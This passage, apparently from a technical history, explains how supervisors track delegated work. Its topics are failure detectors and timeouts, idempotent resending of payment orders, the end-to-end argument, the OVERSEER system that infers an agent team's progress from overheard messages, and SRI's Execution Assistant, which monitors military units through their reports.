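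Neither is of any use alone. A detector that suspects everyone has perfect completeness, and a detector that suspects no one has perfect accuracy.

Chandra and Toueg proved that even the weakest form of accuracy, together with completeness, is enough for consensus as long as more than half of the programs keep working. A program that needs a message from another waits only until the message arrives or the other program appears on its detector's list of suspects, so it does not wait forever. A false suspicion may delay the decision, but it cannot lead two programs to decide differently. If the detector malfunctions for an hour, the programs may make no progress during that time, but they can continue once it recovers.

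This is consistent with the 1985 theorem. No program can implement such a detector in a system with no timing limits, because the detector would make consensus solvable there, which Fischer and colleagues had shown to be impossible. In most systems, the detector therefore relies on assumptions about time.

If the limits are known, a timeout can detect crashes without error. Suppose an executor sends a heartbeat every second and the network always delivers it within two seconds. Successive heartbeats then arrive at most three seconds apart, so a longer silence proves that the executor has crashed.

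Usually the limits are unknown or hold only some of the time. For this case, Chandra and Toueg describe a detector that lengthens its timeouts after mistakes, based on an earlier idea by Dwork and colleagues. Every program regularly sends an "is-alive" message to all the others. If a program stays silent past its timeout, the monitor adds it to the list. If an "is-alive" message then arrives, the monitor removes the sender from the list and lengthens that sender's timeout. As long as some limit on delay eventually holds, the timeout will grow long enough for false suspicions to stop. This works even if the limit is never known, but the monitor cannot determine whether its latest mistake was the last.

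### Choosing a timeout

In many systems, heartbeats also go missing at random. Suppose an executor sends one every second, and the channel loses each one with an independent probability of 5 per cent. The monitor suspects a crash after three misses in a row.

The chance that three given heartbeats all go missing is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. With 86,400 heartbeats a day, a monitor that waits for three misses will raise about ten false alarms a day for a healthy executor. If it waits for five misses, the chance falls to 0.05⁵, or 1 in 3.2 million, and a false alarm occurs about once in five or six weeks. The number of false alarms per day is 86,400 × 0.95 × 0.05ⁿ for n misses, where the factor 0.95 ensures that a long run of losses counts as one alarm.

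| Misses before suspicion | False alarms from one healthy executor | Time from a real crash to suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | About ten a day | 2 to 3 seconds |
| 4 | About one every two days | 3 to 4 seconds |
| 5 | About one every five or six weeks | 4 to 5 seconds |
| 6 | About one every two years | 5 to 6 seconds |

For most tasks, having fewer false alarms would justify waiting two extra seconds, but it might not for a program that controls a moving vehicle. The number of executors also matters. A monitor that watches 1,000 of them would get about 10,000 false alarms a day if it waited for three misses and about 26 if it waited for five.

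If the detector that lengthens its timeout started at three misses and added one after each false alarm, it would move down the table, typically reaching four within a few hours, five about two days later, and six after another five or six weeks. Random losses never stop completely, so this channel does not quite meet the conditions of Chandra and Toueg's proof, but false alarms soon become rare.

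These figures, like the estimate for the commander's missed reports, hold only if losses are independent. If the network fails for ten seconds once a day, ten heartbeats in a row are lost, and every rule in the table produces a false alarm that day. Waiting for five misses instead of three would then make much less difference than the calculation suggests.

The number of false alarms a system can tolerate depends on what it does when it suspects that a program has crashed. Chandra and Toueg contrast their approach with Isis, a set of tools for building distributed programs. When Isis suspected a program, it removed it from its groups, which in effect forced it to crash. The rest of the system therefore never had to handle a suspected program that turned out to be running. But each mistake removed a working program, so the timeout had to be long, more than ten seconds in the version of the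 time. If other programs treat a suspicion only as a hint, the timeout can be much shorter.

Two computers can also mistakenly treat each other as failed. In an interview with Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, Gray described two computers joined by a telephone line. If the line breaks, each carries on alone as if the other were down, and both may pay the same customer $10. Gray said that a reliable system needs at least three computers. With three, a computer that has lost contact with both others can stop, while the two that can still reach each other form a majority and continue.

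A program can be stuck on a task while another part of it keeps sending heartbeats on time, so heartbeats are not evidence of progress.

### Resending an order

Once a timeout has expired, the supervisor has to decide whether to send the order again. Suppose a company's program orders a bank's program to pay a supplier £500 and gets no answer. There are at least three explanations:

- The order never arrived. The supplier has not received the money, and the company should resend.
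- The bank paid, but its confirmation went missing. Resending would pay the supplier twice.
- The order is waiting in a queue. Resending would put a second order behind it.

The company's program receives no reply in each case, so it cannot tell which one occurred. Asking the bank "Have you paid?" helps if the answer is yes. A "no" is less useful because the original order may still be on its way. If the company resends the order after a "no" and the original then arrives, the bank pays twice.

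The usual solution is to make repeats harmless. Programmers call an operation *idempotent* if carrying it out several times has the same effect as carrying it out once. "Set the monthly payment to £500" is idempotent. "Pay £500" is not, but the company can make it so by giving the order a unique number. The bank records the number of each order it handles, and if an order arrives with a number already on record, the bank repeats its earlier answer and pays nothing. The company can then resend the order until it gets an answer, without needing to know which explanation was correct.

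This works only if the bank records the number and makes the payment as a single step, because a crash between the two would leave only one of them done. The bank must also keep the record for as long as an old copy of the order might still arrive, which is forever if delays have no limit.

Some actions take place outside any database and cannot be undone, such as a cash machine dispensing notes. Gray's rule for these actions, in *The Transaction Concept*, is that the device itself should record that it has acted and ignore any repeat of the same command.

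The network cannot do this job. Some networks discard duplicate messages, but Saltzer and colleagues point out that when a program resends an order, the network treats it as a new message. Their example is a user who gets no response from a remote computer and logs in again. Likewise, if an impatient clerk fills in the payment form a second time, the new order gets a new number and the bank pays twice. Only someone who knows what the clerk intended can tell that both orders are for the same payment.

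### The end-to-end argument

Saltzer and colleagues generalized from cases like this to what they called the end-to-end argument. Some functions depend on information that only the applications at the two ends of a connection have. The applications have to provide these functions themselves, because the network can offer at most a partial version that makes the work faster.

Confirming that a task is done is a function of this kind. A network receipt for the payment order, like the ARPANET's acknowledgements, would show only that the order had reached the bank's computer.

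Saltzer and colleagues considered a stronger kind of receipt, in which the receiving computer accepts a message only if it also takes responsibility for making sure the application acts on it. This is enough for some purposes, but not if the application may refuse. It also fails if the action depends on what happens elsewhere, for example if the bank should pay only when a warehouse has agreed to release the goods. In that case the supervisor still needs an answer from each application, and a procedure such as two-phase commit to combine the answers.

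A reliable network is still useful under this argument. Saltzer and colleagues consider a network that loses one message in 100. If a program sends a file as 100 messages and checks it only at the end, the whole file arrives intact about 37 per cent of the time. With 1,000 messages, that happens about once in 23,000 attempts. If the network resends lost messages along the way, the final check nearly always succeeds on the first attempt. The program still needs that check to catch errors outside the network.

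A delivery receipt is useful in the same limited way. It rules out one explanation for the bank's silence, that the order never arrived, so the company knows to look for the problem at the bank.

Firewalls, caches and other later changes to the internet put more functions inside the network and led engineers to question the end-to-end principle. Moors reviews these challenges in *A critical review of “End-to-end arguments in system design”* and argues that trust is an important criterion for deciding where a function belongs. In delegated work, the executor is the far end of the connection. A company that does not trust the bank's reply "Paid" has to check with the supplier.

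## 1999 to 2002: inferring a team's progress from its routine messages

Airline pilots keep track of the traffic around them by listening to other crews' exchanges with the controller. Agents that share a task already have to tell each other certain things, such as when to begin the next step. A listener who overhears these messages and knows the plan can work out how far the task has got.

Kaminka and colleagues built a program called OVERSEER to do this. It monitored teams of 11 to 20 software agents that rehearsed the evacuation of civilians from a threatened location. In the 11-agent version, one agent received a human commander's instructions, another planned routes, a third looked up enemy threats, and eight flew simulated helicopters as transports or escorts. As Tambe, Pynadath and colleagues explain in *Adaptive Agent Integration Architectures for Heterogeneous Team Members* (2000),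 the agents had different developers, ran on different operating systems and had no built-in ability to work as a team.

During trial runs, operators in different states sometimes had to make frantic phone calls to check that everything was working. Even with all the computers in one room, it was very hard to tell from the agents' various screens what the whole team was doing.

### The case against reports

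In *Monitoring Deployed Agent Teams* (2001), Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe raise four objections to the obvious remedy of having each agent report its status to the monitor. The main one is that someone would have to change the agents. Several government laboratories and universities were already running them, and code for sending extra reports could upset their carefully designed timing, which would force other developers to make changes too.

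The information that agents must report also depends on how the monitor is used. A display of the team's progress needs each agent's current step, while a program that looks for faults may need the agent's beliefs. Each new use could therefore require another round of changes at every site.

Reports also cost bandwidth and processing time. Kaminka and colleagues estimated how many messages 11 agents would send in a 15-minute run:

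| What the agents send | Messages in 15 minutes | Average for each agent |
|---|---|---|
| Status reports at regular intervals | About 50,000 | Five a second |
| Reports only when a step starts or ends | About 2,000 | One every 5 seconds |
| Routine messages to teammates | About 100 | One every 100 seconds |

The figure of 50,000 would be lower if the monitor could be less up to date, because agents could then report less often. Comparing 2,000 with 100 is fairer, since both count messages about changes of step, but reports would still multiply the traffic by twenty. Agents also varied widely around these averages, and some sent only one or two messages in a whole run.

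The last objection is that report-based monitoring needs a reliable and secure channel. This objection is weaker than the others, because overheard messages travel over the same network and can also go missing. Kaminka and colleagues reply that a monitor that has the plan can fill the gaps by inference. But a monitor that receives reports could make the same inferences if it had the plan, so the advantage comes from having the plan rather than from overhearing.

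Kaminka and colleagues did not rule out reports where developers can easily add them, and Wilkins and colleagues later defended reports for teams whose members already sent them.

### What teammates tell each other

Tambe and colleagues turned the separate agents into a team by giving each one a *proxy*, a program that coordinated with the other proxies on its behalf. The proxies shared a plan, a tree of about 40 steps. "Evacuate" was at the top and contained "process orders" and "execute mission". Lower levels included flying the route and then operations at the landing zone, which were divided into transport and escort operations. A second tree showed which agents belonged to which subteams, and each step in the plan was assigned to a team.

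To keep the network from filling up, the proxies announced only some of their steps. They followed a set of rules called STEAM, which Tambe had developed for simulated helicopters and football players. Suppose an agent learns something that ends a shared step. Under the rule that Tambe gives in *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997), it tells the others only if:

chance that they do not already know × cost of the resulting confusion > cost of a message

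For example, suppose sending a message means a loss of 1 unit, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the others do not know. If confusion would mean a loss of 10 units, the expected loss from silence is 0.5, so the agent sends nothing. If confusion would mean a loss of 1,000, the expected loss is 50, so the agent sends the message. Tambe's helicopter pilots therefore did not announce reaching a point on their route when visibility was good, but they did announce enemy tanks.

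A supervisor who listens in therefore gets messages mainly when the team might otherwise lose coordination. Between those points the team may send no messages, however much work it is doing. The same event may also produce a message on one occasion and not on another, for example if visibility changes.

Each message named its sender, the team it was for, and a step that was starting or ending. In one, the proxy for the command-input agent told the whole team that it could stop working out the number of helicopters, because the number was now known. OVERSEER received these messages along with both trees, which the operators had already written to set up the team. It needed only the names of the steps, not the details of how an agent carried them out.

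In *Representing Conversations for Scalable Overhearing* (2006), Gutnik and Kaminka call this *message monitoring*. They contrast it with *state monitoring*, which is direct access to a participant's record of where a conversation stands. They also list other uses for overhearing, such as detecting failed interactions and finding chances to offer help without interrupting.

### Updating on a message

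For each agent and each step, OVERSEER stores the probability that the agent is on that step now. It also stores the probability that the agent is *blocked*, meaning that it has finished a step but not begun the next, perhaps because it is still sending a message. To update these figures, it uses three kinds of number, which its operators can estimate from earlier runs:

- π(W→X) is the probability that an agent that has just finished step W goes on to step X.
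- μ(W→X) is the probability that the agent sends a message when it makes that change.
- The average duration of each step determines how likely the step is to end in a given interval.

If an agent announces that it is starting a step, and that step appears only once in the plan, its probability becomes 1. But some steps appear more than once. The helicopters land troops first to pick up the civilians and later to drop them off, and a message that says "landing troops" fits both. OVERSEER then weights each possibility X by what could have come before it:

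P(X | message) ∝ Σ μ(W→X) × π(W→X) × b(W)

The sum covers every step W that can come just before X, and b(W) is the probability, before the message, that the agent had finished W and was blocked. The symbol ∝ means that OVERSEER then scales the results so they add up to 1.

Here is an example with invented figures. The pick-up follows the flight out, and the drop-off follows the flight back.

| | Flight has just ended, b | Landing comes next, π | Agent announces it, μ | Product |
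|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-up | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Drop-off | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.08 |

The products add up to 0.20, so the probability of a pick-up is 0.12 / 0.20, or 60 per cent, and the probability of a drop-off is 40 per cent. Before the message, the flight out was three times as likely as the flight back to have just ended. After the message, it is only 1.5 times as likely, because the agent is more likely to announce a drop-off than a pick-up.

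A message that a step has ended establishes that the agent has left that step, but not what it is doing now. OVERSEER therefore calculates the same product for each step that could follow. It then adjusts the rest of the tree, since an agent landing troops must also be carrying out the larger steps that contain the landing.

### Updating on silence

OVERSEER must also update its estimates when no message arrives, because agents often change steps without sending one. It models the chance of a step ending within time t as 1 − e^(−t/D), where D is the step's average duration. Under this model, a step that takes ten minutes on average is as likely to end in the next minute when it has already run for an hour as when it has just begun. This is unrealistic for a flight of known length, but it lets OVERSEER work from its current probabilities without storing the history. The computing time for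 one agent grows in proportion to the size of the plan, whereas with a standard, more general method it would grow exponentially.

Silence affects the estimate of what comes next. If an agent has finished X and moved on without a message, the probability that it went to Y is:

P(Y | X finished, no message) = (1 − μ(X→Y)) × π(X→Y) / Σ (1 − μ(X→Z)) × π(X→Z)

Here the sum covers every step Z that could follow X. Suppose that after a flight, a helicopter lands 80 per cent of the time and announces 90 per cent of its landings. The rest of the time it waits in the air and never announces this. The weights are 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for landing unannounced and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for waiting. If the flight has ended and the helicopter has sent no message, the probability that it is waiting is 0.2 / (0.08 + 0.2), or about 71 per cent, even though it lands four times as often as it waits.

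Often the supervisor's question is simply whether a step has finished. Suppose a step lasts 10 minutes on average and 20 minutes pass in silence. Without any information from messages, the chance that it is still running is e^(−2), or 13.5 per cent. Let a be the probability that the agent announces the finish and d the probability that the channel delivers the announcement. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the step is still running after 20 silent minutes is:

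0.135 / (0.135 + 0.865 × (1 − a × d))

| Agent announces the finish | Channel delivers the message | Chance the step is still running |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Makes no difference | 13.5% |
| Nine times in ten | Always | 61% |
| Always | Always | 100% |
| Nine times in ten | Half the time | 22% |

Silence is evidence that the work continues only if the supervisor would probably have heard when it finished. A supervisor who does not realise that the channel is losing half its messages will put the chance that the work continues at 61 per cent when it should be 22 per cent. These agents send messages only when something has changed, so unnoticed losses have the opposite effect to the one they have with heartbeats.

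The calculation also leaves out crashes. Suppose the agent always announces when it finishes, the channel always works, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the agent crashed before finishing. After 20 silent minutes, the step is certainly unfinished, but there is a 28 per cent chance that nobody is working on it. Overhearing alone cannot distinguish a crashed agent from one that is still working, so the supervisor would also need a failure detector.

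OVERSEER's own rule differs slightly because it allows for a pause between the end of a step and the message. If the end of a step should have produced a message and none has arrived, OVERSEER treats the agent as blocked. In the second row of the table, it would give a 13.5 per cent probability that the step is still running, about 78 per cent that the agent is blocked, and about 9 per cent that the agent has moved on. This suits a supervisor who needs to know whether the next step has begun, but the rule takes longer to determine whether the current step is over.

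### One message for the whole team

Kaminka and colleagues first ran these calculations separately for each agent, using only the messages that agent sent. On average, the program's best guess was right less than 4 per cent of the time.

The team sent only about one message for every 20 changes of step, so OVERSEER depended almost entirely on average durations. These were a poor guide because the actual durations varied so much. Flying a route could take anywhere from 15 seconds to almost two minutes. The route planner usually answered within seconds, but if it crashed, the other agents waited a long time before a timeout expired.

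The solution was to stop treating the agents as independent. Members of a team try to carry out shared steps together, which Kaminka and colleagues call *coherence*, and OVERSEER uses this to infer what the silent members are doing. Kaminka and Tambe had earlier used relationships between teammates to detect failures of teamwork, in *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (2000).

One message can be enough to infer the status of all eight helicopters. Suppose they are all flying to the landing zone, and one transport announces that it has begun transport operations. The transports begin this step together, so the others have probably begun it too. Transport operations are part of the landing-zone operations, which the transports and escorts also begin together, so the escorts must have arrived and begun their part, escort operations.

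Coherence also reduces the number of possibilities. If each of 11 agents could be on either of two shared steps, there are 2¹¹, or 2,048, combinations, but the agents are all on the same step in only two of them.

An algorithm called YOYO* takes advantage of this by using one copy of the plan for the whole team. The probability attached to a step is the probability that the entire team assigned to it is carrying it out. When a message arrives, YOYO* works as follows:

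1. It looks up the sender's subteam and finds the steps in the plan that fit the message and that this subteam may carry out.
2. It raises the probability of those steps and of the smaller steps that begin them.
3. It moves up to the larger step that contains them and raises its probability to match.
4. If a larger team shares that step, it moves down the other branches and rescales the probabilities for the other subteams.
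5. It repeats the last two operations until it reaches the top of the plan.

The name refers to this movement up and down. When there is no message, YOYO* moves probabilities forward in time as before, but it does not split them between operations that the team can carry out at the same time. If the probability that the helicopters have reached the landing zone is 0.6, then transport operations and escort operations each get 0.6. For a single agent, OVERSEER would have split the 0.6 between them, because one agent can do only one or the other.

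YOYO* needed 66 entries to represent the plan for the 11-agent team, whereas separate copies of the plan, one for each agent, needed 726. Each further agent would add 66 entries to the separate copies but only one entry to YOYO*'s tree of teams.

### What YOYO* cannot represent

In exchange for this saving, YOYO* cannot represent a disagreement between agents over a step that they should be carrying out together. If one transport does not receive the message about landing and flies on, YOYO* still places it at the landing zone with the others. YOYO* can represent agents doing different jobs at the same time if the plan assigns them, as it does for the transports and escorts.

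This limitation is serious for a supervisor, who most needs to know when an executor has gone astray. Kaminka and colleagues reply that YOYO* can still detect many disagreements, because a message that conflicts with its current picture of the team shows that something is wrong. But until the lost helicopter sends such a message, its silence looks the same as that of a helicopter that has landed with the others.

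Gutnik and Kaminka describe a similar trade-off in tracking a conversation. With one message and two participants, four situations are possible, depending on whether the sender has sent the message and whether the receiver believes it has arrived. If another mechanism guarantees delivery, the monitor needs to represent only the two situations in which both or neither of these things has happened. This uses less memory, but the monitor cannot represent a message that is still on its way.

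### Predicting when the team will send a message

Silence is most informative when a message is expected. For example, the team asked its information agent about threats before flying each route, so if the agent had not yet replied, OVERSEER could infer that the team had not begun a new route.

It is often easier to predict that some agent will send a message than to predict which one. For example, nobody can predict which helicopter will find the civilians first, but whichever does will announce their location. YOYO* therefore redefines μ as the probability that at least one team member sends a message when the team changes steps.

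OVERSEER learned these predictions by memorisation. During a run, it recorded which steps the agents announced and whether they announced each one at its start or its end. Kaminka and colleagues trained it on one run and used what it had learned unchanged on others, where it considerably reduced the number of steps the team might be on.

Operators could also ask for an extra message. Tambe and colleagues report that operators often complained that they could not tell whether the team was working at the landing zone or flying to or from it. The researchers then had the proxies announce the start of landing-zone operations. In one test, this added only one exchange of messages, the 24th, but greatly reduced the uncertainty from the 16th exchange onwards. Until the announcement came, OVERSEER could infer that landing-zone operations had not begun.

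The extra message was in effect a report. Adding it was a small change, but it gave up part of the original advantage of overhearing, which was that nobody had to alter what the agents sent.

### How often OVERSEER was right

Kaminka and colleagues tested OVERSEER on ten runs of 10 to 20 minutes, comparing its most likely answer with the team's actual status 22 to 45 times in each run. When it combined coherence, average durations and predicted messages, OVERSEER was right 84 per cent of the time on average, with a low of 72 per cent in its worst run and a high of 97 per cent in its best.

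Coherence alone, with a random choice among the remaining possibilities, raised accuracy by 15 to 30 percentage points. In almost all the runs, adding predicted messages to coherence worked better than adding average durations. Predictions often left only one or two possibilities, compared with often 10 to 20 without them, so even a random choice had a good chance of being right.

Average durations became a better guide than OVERSEER's predictions in two runs where more agents than usual crashed or stopped responding. OVERSEER had learned its predictions from successful runs, but in these two the agents were sending messages about the failures. Crashes do not explain all the variation, since the predictions still worked well in some other runs that included failures.

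The team eventually completed its task in every run. The tests therefore show how well OVERSEER follows a team that recovers from problems, but not how well it would follow one that fails altogether. They also cover only one application, and OVERSEER had its full plan.

#### Lost messages

To test the effect of a poor channel, the researchers hid a random 10 per cent of the messages from OVERSEER in the best run, the worst run and one of the two with many failures. They repeated this three times for each run. They also lowered the probability of each predicted message from 1 to 0.9, because OVERSEER would otherwise have kept waiting for messages it had already missed.

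Moderate message losses did limited damage. Average accuracy fell by less than 8 per cent in the best run, hardly at all in the worst, and by slightly more than 10 per cent in the run with many failures. But the conditions were favourable, because OVERSEER had the correct loss rate, the losses were random, and the agents themselves still received every message. A real network fault could also cut the agents off from each other and cause the kind of disagreement that YOYO* cannot represent.

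In large systems, a listener may miss messages because there are too many agents to cover, so it has to choose which ones to overhear. Gutnik and Kaminka point out in *From Centralized to Distributed Selective Overhearing* that earlier research had assumed one listener could receive everything.

#### Comparison with people

Five people new to the task tried it on the same three runs. They received printed copies of the messages, the time that passed after each, both trees and the average durations. They could take as long as they liked but could not look ahead or change earlier answers. They were right about 60 per cent of the time on average, and less than 70 per cent even in their best run.

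The only expert was Kaminka, who already knew these particular runs. OVERSEER did better than Kaminka in two of them and much worse in the third, which was its worst run. Its accuracy varied from run to run much as the novices' did, while Kaminka's stayed fairly constant. With a single expert, the comparison can show only that OVERSEER performed in the same range as someone who knew the system very well.

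### The assumption that messages are true

All these results depend on truthful messages. Kaminka and colleagues state this assumption and build it into the calculations. When an agent announces that a step has ended, the probability that it is still on that step drops to zero, regardless of earlier evidence. They acknowledge that if an agent mistakenly sends an incorrect message, OVERSEER will make a corresponding mistake.

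Because OVERSEER assumes the team is coherent, one agent's error can distort its estimate for the whole team. Suppose a helicopter pilot agent miscalculates its position and announces that the flight is over. OVERSEER then infers that all eight helicopters are at the landing zone. If the others can tell that they have not arrived and fly on, OVERSEER is wrong about all of them.

If they believe the message, however, they will begin landing-zone operations in the wrong place. OVERSEER will then correctly identify their current step, but the flight will not have achieved its purpose. Discovering this would require a state check, as with the squad leader's "At Golf".

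A more cautious monitor could treat a message as strong evidence instead of proof. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the flight is over, and that the agent announces the end 90 per cent of the time when it is over and 5 per cent of the time when it is not. After an announcement, the probability that the flight has ended is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.035), or about 89 per cent. If the agent instead announces the end 30 per cent of the time when the flight is not over, the probability is only 56 per cent. But OVERSEER's designers specialised its algorithms for conclusive messages, so the designers would have to change the algorithms as well as estimate how often agents are wrong.

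Routine messages may be more trustworthy than reports, because a false message to a teammate disrupts the sender's own task, while a false report to a supervisor may have no effect on the work. This protection weakens if the executors know that the supervisor is listening and want to make a good impression. A squad leader who is running late could ask the neighbouring unit to hold its fire long before the squad reaches the bridge, so that the commander overhears and thinks the squad is on time. The unit would then hold its fire needlessly, which would not happen if the leader lied only to the commander.

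## 2003: tracking soldiers and robots through the reports they send

Soldiers who carry GPS devices can report their positions without stopping to speak. A commander with several hundred such soldiers will receive more reports than anyone can read. Wilkins and colleagues wrote the Execution Assistant to handle this problem. It compares incoming reports with the plan and alerts the commander when a difference matters. One version tracked simulated Army units, and another tracked small teams of robots. Both use report-based monitoring, which Kaminka and colleagues had decided against for OVERSEER.

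### A forerunner for air campaigns

The Execution Assistant builds on the Continuous Planning and Execution Framework, a program that SRI International developed in 1997 and 1998 for commanders of air campaigns. Myers (2000), in *JFACC Continuous Planning and Execution*, calls the program's task indirect execution because pilots and other people would carry out the plan. The program might not receive word of whether a mission had succeeded, or even whether it had taken place. Reports could arrive long after the event, and redirecting the people involved could take a lot of time and resources.

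The framework waits for a report on each action, in the order of the plan, and records a success, a failure or an unknown outcome. If a reconnaissance flight comes before a strike, the framework must record the outcome of the flight before that of the strike. One late report can therefore delay the processing of others that have already arrived. The framework also can't use a report that the strike is over as evidence that the flight probably took place. Myers notes that a more general method would accept outcomes in any order.

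Planners often include spare missions, so the framework could wait until more than a set number had failed before replanning. Even if every mission succeeded, the commander might judge that the attack had not opened a gap in the enemy's air defences. Myers calls this an *unattributable failure*, because no single action is to blame. The framework relied on a person to notice it, since the reports on individual missions would all be favourable.

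The framework also monitored changes in the world that could undermine the plan. It collected the conditions that each action required, leaving out those that never change, such as geography, and those that earlier actions in the plan would bring about. The remaining conditions had to be true from the start, for example that a certain base faced no threat. PLANEX derived its kernels in a similar way, but it could observe the world directly, while the framework depended on intelligence reports.

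SRI tested the framework only with a simple simulator, which Myers calls "zero-fidelity". It produced successes, failures and missing outcomes at rates that the user set, without modelling the battle. After sending each status report, the simulator waited for the framework to confirm receipt, so reports never piled up or arrived out of order. Myers's team had planned to use statistics from these simulations to measure how well the framework worked, but the programme that funded it ended more than a year early.

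### The reply to the four objections

Wilkins and colleagues accept that reports were a poor choice for OVERSEER's team. They argue that their own soldiers and robots were in a different position:

| Objection to reports | Reply | What remains of the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has to change the agents | The agents already report, or can carry a GPS device | It still applies to software that nobody can easily modify |
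| Each new use needs different reports | The existing reports are enough for the current uses | New functions could require new reports |
| Reports overload the agents and the network | The network has enough bandwidth | The bandwidth depends on the radio conditions |
| Reports need a reliable, secure channel | The human in charge can allow for missing reports | The human has to know that a report is missing |

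The claim about bandwidth is based on the design of the network. Soldiers' devices passed reports to one another without a central server, and sent each report only to people for whom it was relevant because of their task, location or place in the hierarchy. Devices near the sensors combined several readings of the same object into one report before sending it on.

These economies were necessary because soldiers on foot had an "extreme paucity" of bandwidth and power, according to *Peer to peer information management for tactical situation awareness systems* (Hinchion, Mulgaonkar and colleagues, including Wilkins, 2003). The system it describes was part of a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, which was also developing a new radio. According to AFCEA's *Battlefield Cognizance Tool Points to Future*, the radio was to send between 10 bits and 4 million bits a second,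 with the lowest rates for soldiers tens of miles from their unit.

Suppose a position report takes 200 bits. The Execution Assistant was designed to handle about a dozen reports a second, or 2,400 bits a second, which is a negligible load at the radio's top speed. At 100 bits a second, however, a single report takes two seconds, and a squad of ten could update all its positions only every 20 seconds. The reply to the critics therefore holds for a unit in good contact, but it is weaker for a squad behind a ridge.

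OVERSEER used its plan to infer what a silent team was probably doing. The Execution Assistant leaves more of this inference to the commander, but one of its alerts warns that a subordinate unit's position is unknown.

### What happens to the 07:00 order

The commander enters the squad's task as a *move mission*. The entry names the unit, its destination, its route and its formation, and gives a time for the start and the end. Each time has a type, such as "at", "no earlier than" or "no later than". For this example, the squad must start at 05:30 and reach Objective Golf no later than 07:00. The program then works as follows:

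1. It records what it expects. Three routines for move missions list when the squad should start, when it should finish, and where it should be at what time.
2. It waits for someone to confirm the start. Battalion, company and platoon commanders each have their own copy of the program, and a subordinate's copy can send the confirmation. If the squad has no copy, the commander can enter the confirmation after hearing it by radio.
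3. It filters the location reports, discarding those that concern other units or show no change.
4. It checks each remaining report for a risk that friendly units will fire on each other. It then compares the position with the one it expected, and deletes the report.
5. It checks the deadline with a *timed monitor*, which waits for either the expected event or the end of a countdown, whichever comes first.

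A timed monitor records a success if an event expected at about time t occurs within f seconds of t. Other versions check only whether the event is late, only whether it is early, or whether it falls within a fixed window. Each monitor runs separately, so the program can check one squad while waiting for another.

By default, the program lets the squad be up to 30 seconds late and up to 150 metres from its expected position. If nobody has confirmed the squad's arrival by 07:00:30, the commander gets a schedule alert. A plan that depends on close coordination can use a smaller tolerance, such as 10 seconds.

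A timed monitor can track the squad only through its reports. If the squad arrives at 06:59 but its confirmation takes two minutes to arrive, the commander gets a false alert. If the leader confirms arrival at 06:58 but is on the wrong hill, the monitor records a success.

Even a correct schedule alert may come too late. At 07:00:30, the second squad has already begun to cross the valley. The plan envelopes in Phoenix could provide a warning before the deadline by comparing the distance left with the time left. Wilkins and colleagues write that envelopes would fit easily into their program, but they left predicting failures for future work.

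Comparing positions can give earlier notice. In one simulated battle, a platoon strayed a kilometre south of its set route, and the company commander's program raised an out-of-position alert at 07:58. Seven minutes later, the platoon came close to a platoon from another company, and the battalion and company commanders' programs both warned of a friendly-fire risk. A monitor that waited only for confirmations of the start and end of the move would not have detected the deviation while the platoon was moving.

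### Deciding whether the squad has arrived

Wilkins and colleagues pointed out that the average of a squad's positions can be a place where nobody is standing, so they attached a rule to each kind of task. They identified 62 kinds in Army field manuals and wrote programs for 37. A general rule can serve several tasks, so five kinds of movement share one test of arrival. When two units have to meet at a coordination point, the program checks whether at least one member of each has reached it.

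But the program still uses the average for movements. Suppose nine soldiers are on Golf and the tenth lies injured two kilometres back, with a GPS device still transmitting. The average position is 200 metres from Golf, which exceeds the default tolerance, so the program treats the squad as out of position. If instead five soldiers are a kilometre north of Golf and five are a kilometre south, the average is exactly on Golf, so the program treats the squad as in position.

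Counting the soldiers within 150 metres of the objective would avoid both errors, though the commander would still have to say how many are enough for the task. The program's structure allows this rule, because a programmer can replace the test for one kind of task without changing the others.

### Comparing the leader's word with the GPS

The Execution Assistant receives two kinds of evidence about a move. The executor confirms that the task has started or ended, and a device sends a GPS position, which doesn't depend on whether the executor believes the task is done. The leader on the wrong hill can sincerely confirm arrival, but the squad's devices will give the position of the wrong hill. The program can detect this conflict because it includes a routine that checks a unit's position at the end of its task.

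An example with invented figures shows how much the second source can add. Suppose the squad has an 80 per cent chance of being on Golf at 07:00. A leader who is there confirms it 95 per cent of the time, and a leader who is not there does so by mistake 10 per cent of the time. The devices give the wrong answer 2 per cent of the time in either case. If the two kinds of error are independent, Bayes' rule gives these probabilities:

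| Leader's message | Position from GPS | Chance the squad is on Golf | A likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "At Golf" | On Golf | Over 99.9% | The squad has arrived |
| "At Golf" | Elsewhere | 44% | The leader has misread the map, or the devices are wrong |
| None | On Golf | 92% | The leader has not called in, or the message is lost |
| None | Elsewhere | Under 1% | The squad is late |

Based on the leader's message alone, the probability would be about 97 per cent. The conflicting GPS position reduces it to 44 per cent, which is a good reason for the commander to hold the second squad back and find out more.

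The comparison is much less useful if both sources depend on the same equipment. A leader who reads the squad's position from a faulty GPS receiver may report an arrival when the squad is somewhere else, and the receiver will transmit the same wrong position. A deliberate lie is harder to sustain, because a leader faking an arrival would also have to move or tamper with the devices.

GPS also fails inside buildings, so DARPA's radio used other methods there, such as measuring its position relative to other radios. DARPA's *Enhanced Communications and Situational Awareness Demonstrated* (2002) describes a trial in which about 50 soldiers rehearsed rescuing a helicopter crew in a mock city. The radios correctly identified the floor and room where the crew was.

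Position reports can confirm only the part of a task that depends on location. If the squad's task is to fire on a crossroads, GPS can show that the soldiers are where they could fire on it, but not that they fired or hit anything. The Execution Assistant tracks only times and places, so it does not raise an alert when, for example, a unit has lost too many soldiers to complete its task.

### When an alert is worth an interruption

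Commanders would soon switch off a program that reported every deviation. Wilkins and colleagues therefore distinguish the *value of information*, which is how much a fact would help the commander make a decision, from the *value of an alert*, which also takes into account how disruptive it would be to interrupt the commander.

The two usually rise and fall together, but not always. News that a squad is late may be useful and still not justify interrupting a commander who is dealing with an ambush. Conversely, a reminder of something the commander learned an hour ago isn't news, but it may be valuable if it matters to the next decision. Confirmation that everything is going to plan can also be valuable, because it supports the decision to continue.

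Decision theory offers formulas for the value of information, but they require a list of the possible choices, their outcomes and what each outcome is worth. Wilkins and colleagues did not think they could supply these for a battle. A commander might care, for instance, about how the foreign press would report an operation. Instead, they developed rules of thumb with military experts and sorted alerts into four priority levels. The highest, *flash*, is generally for threats to life.

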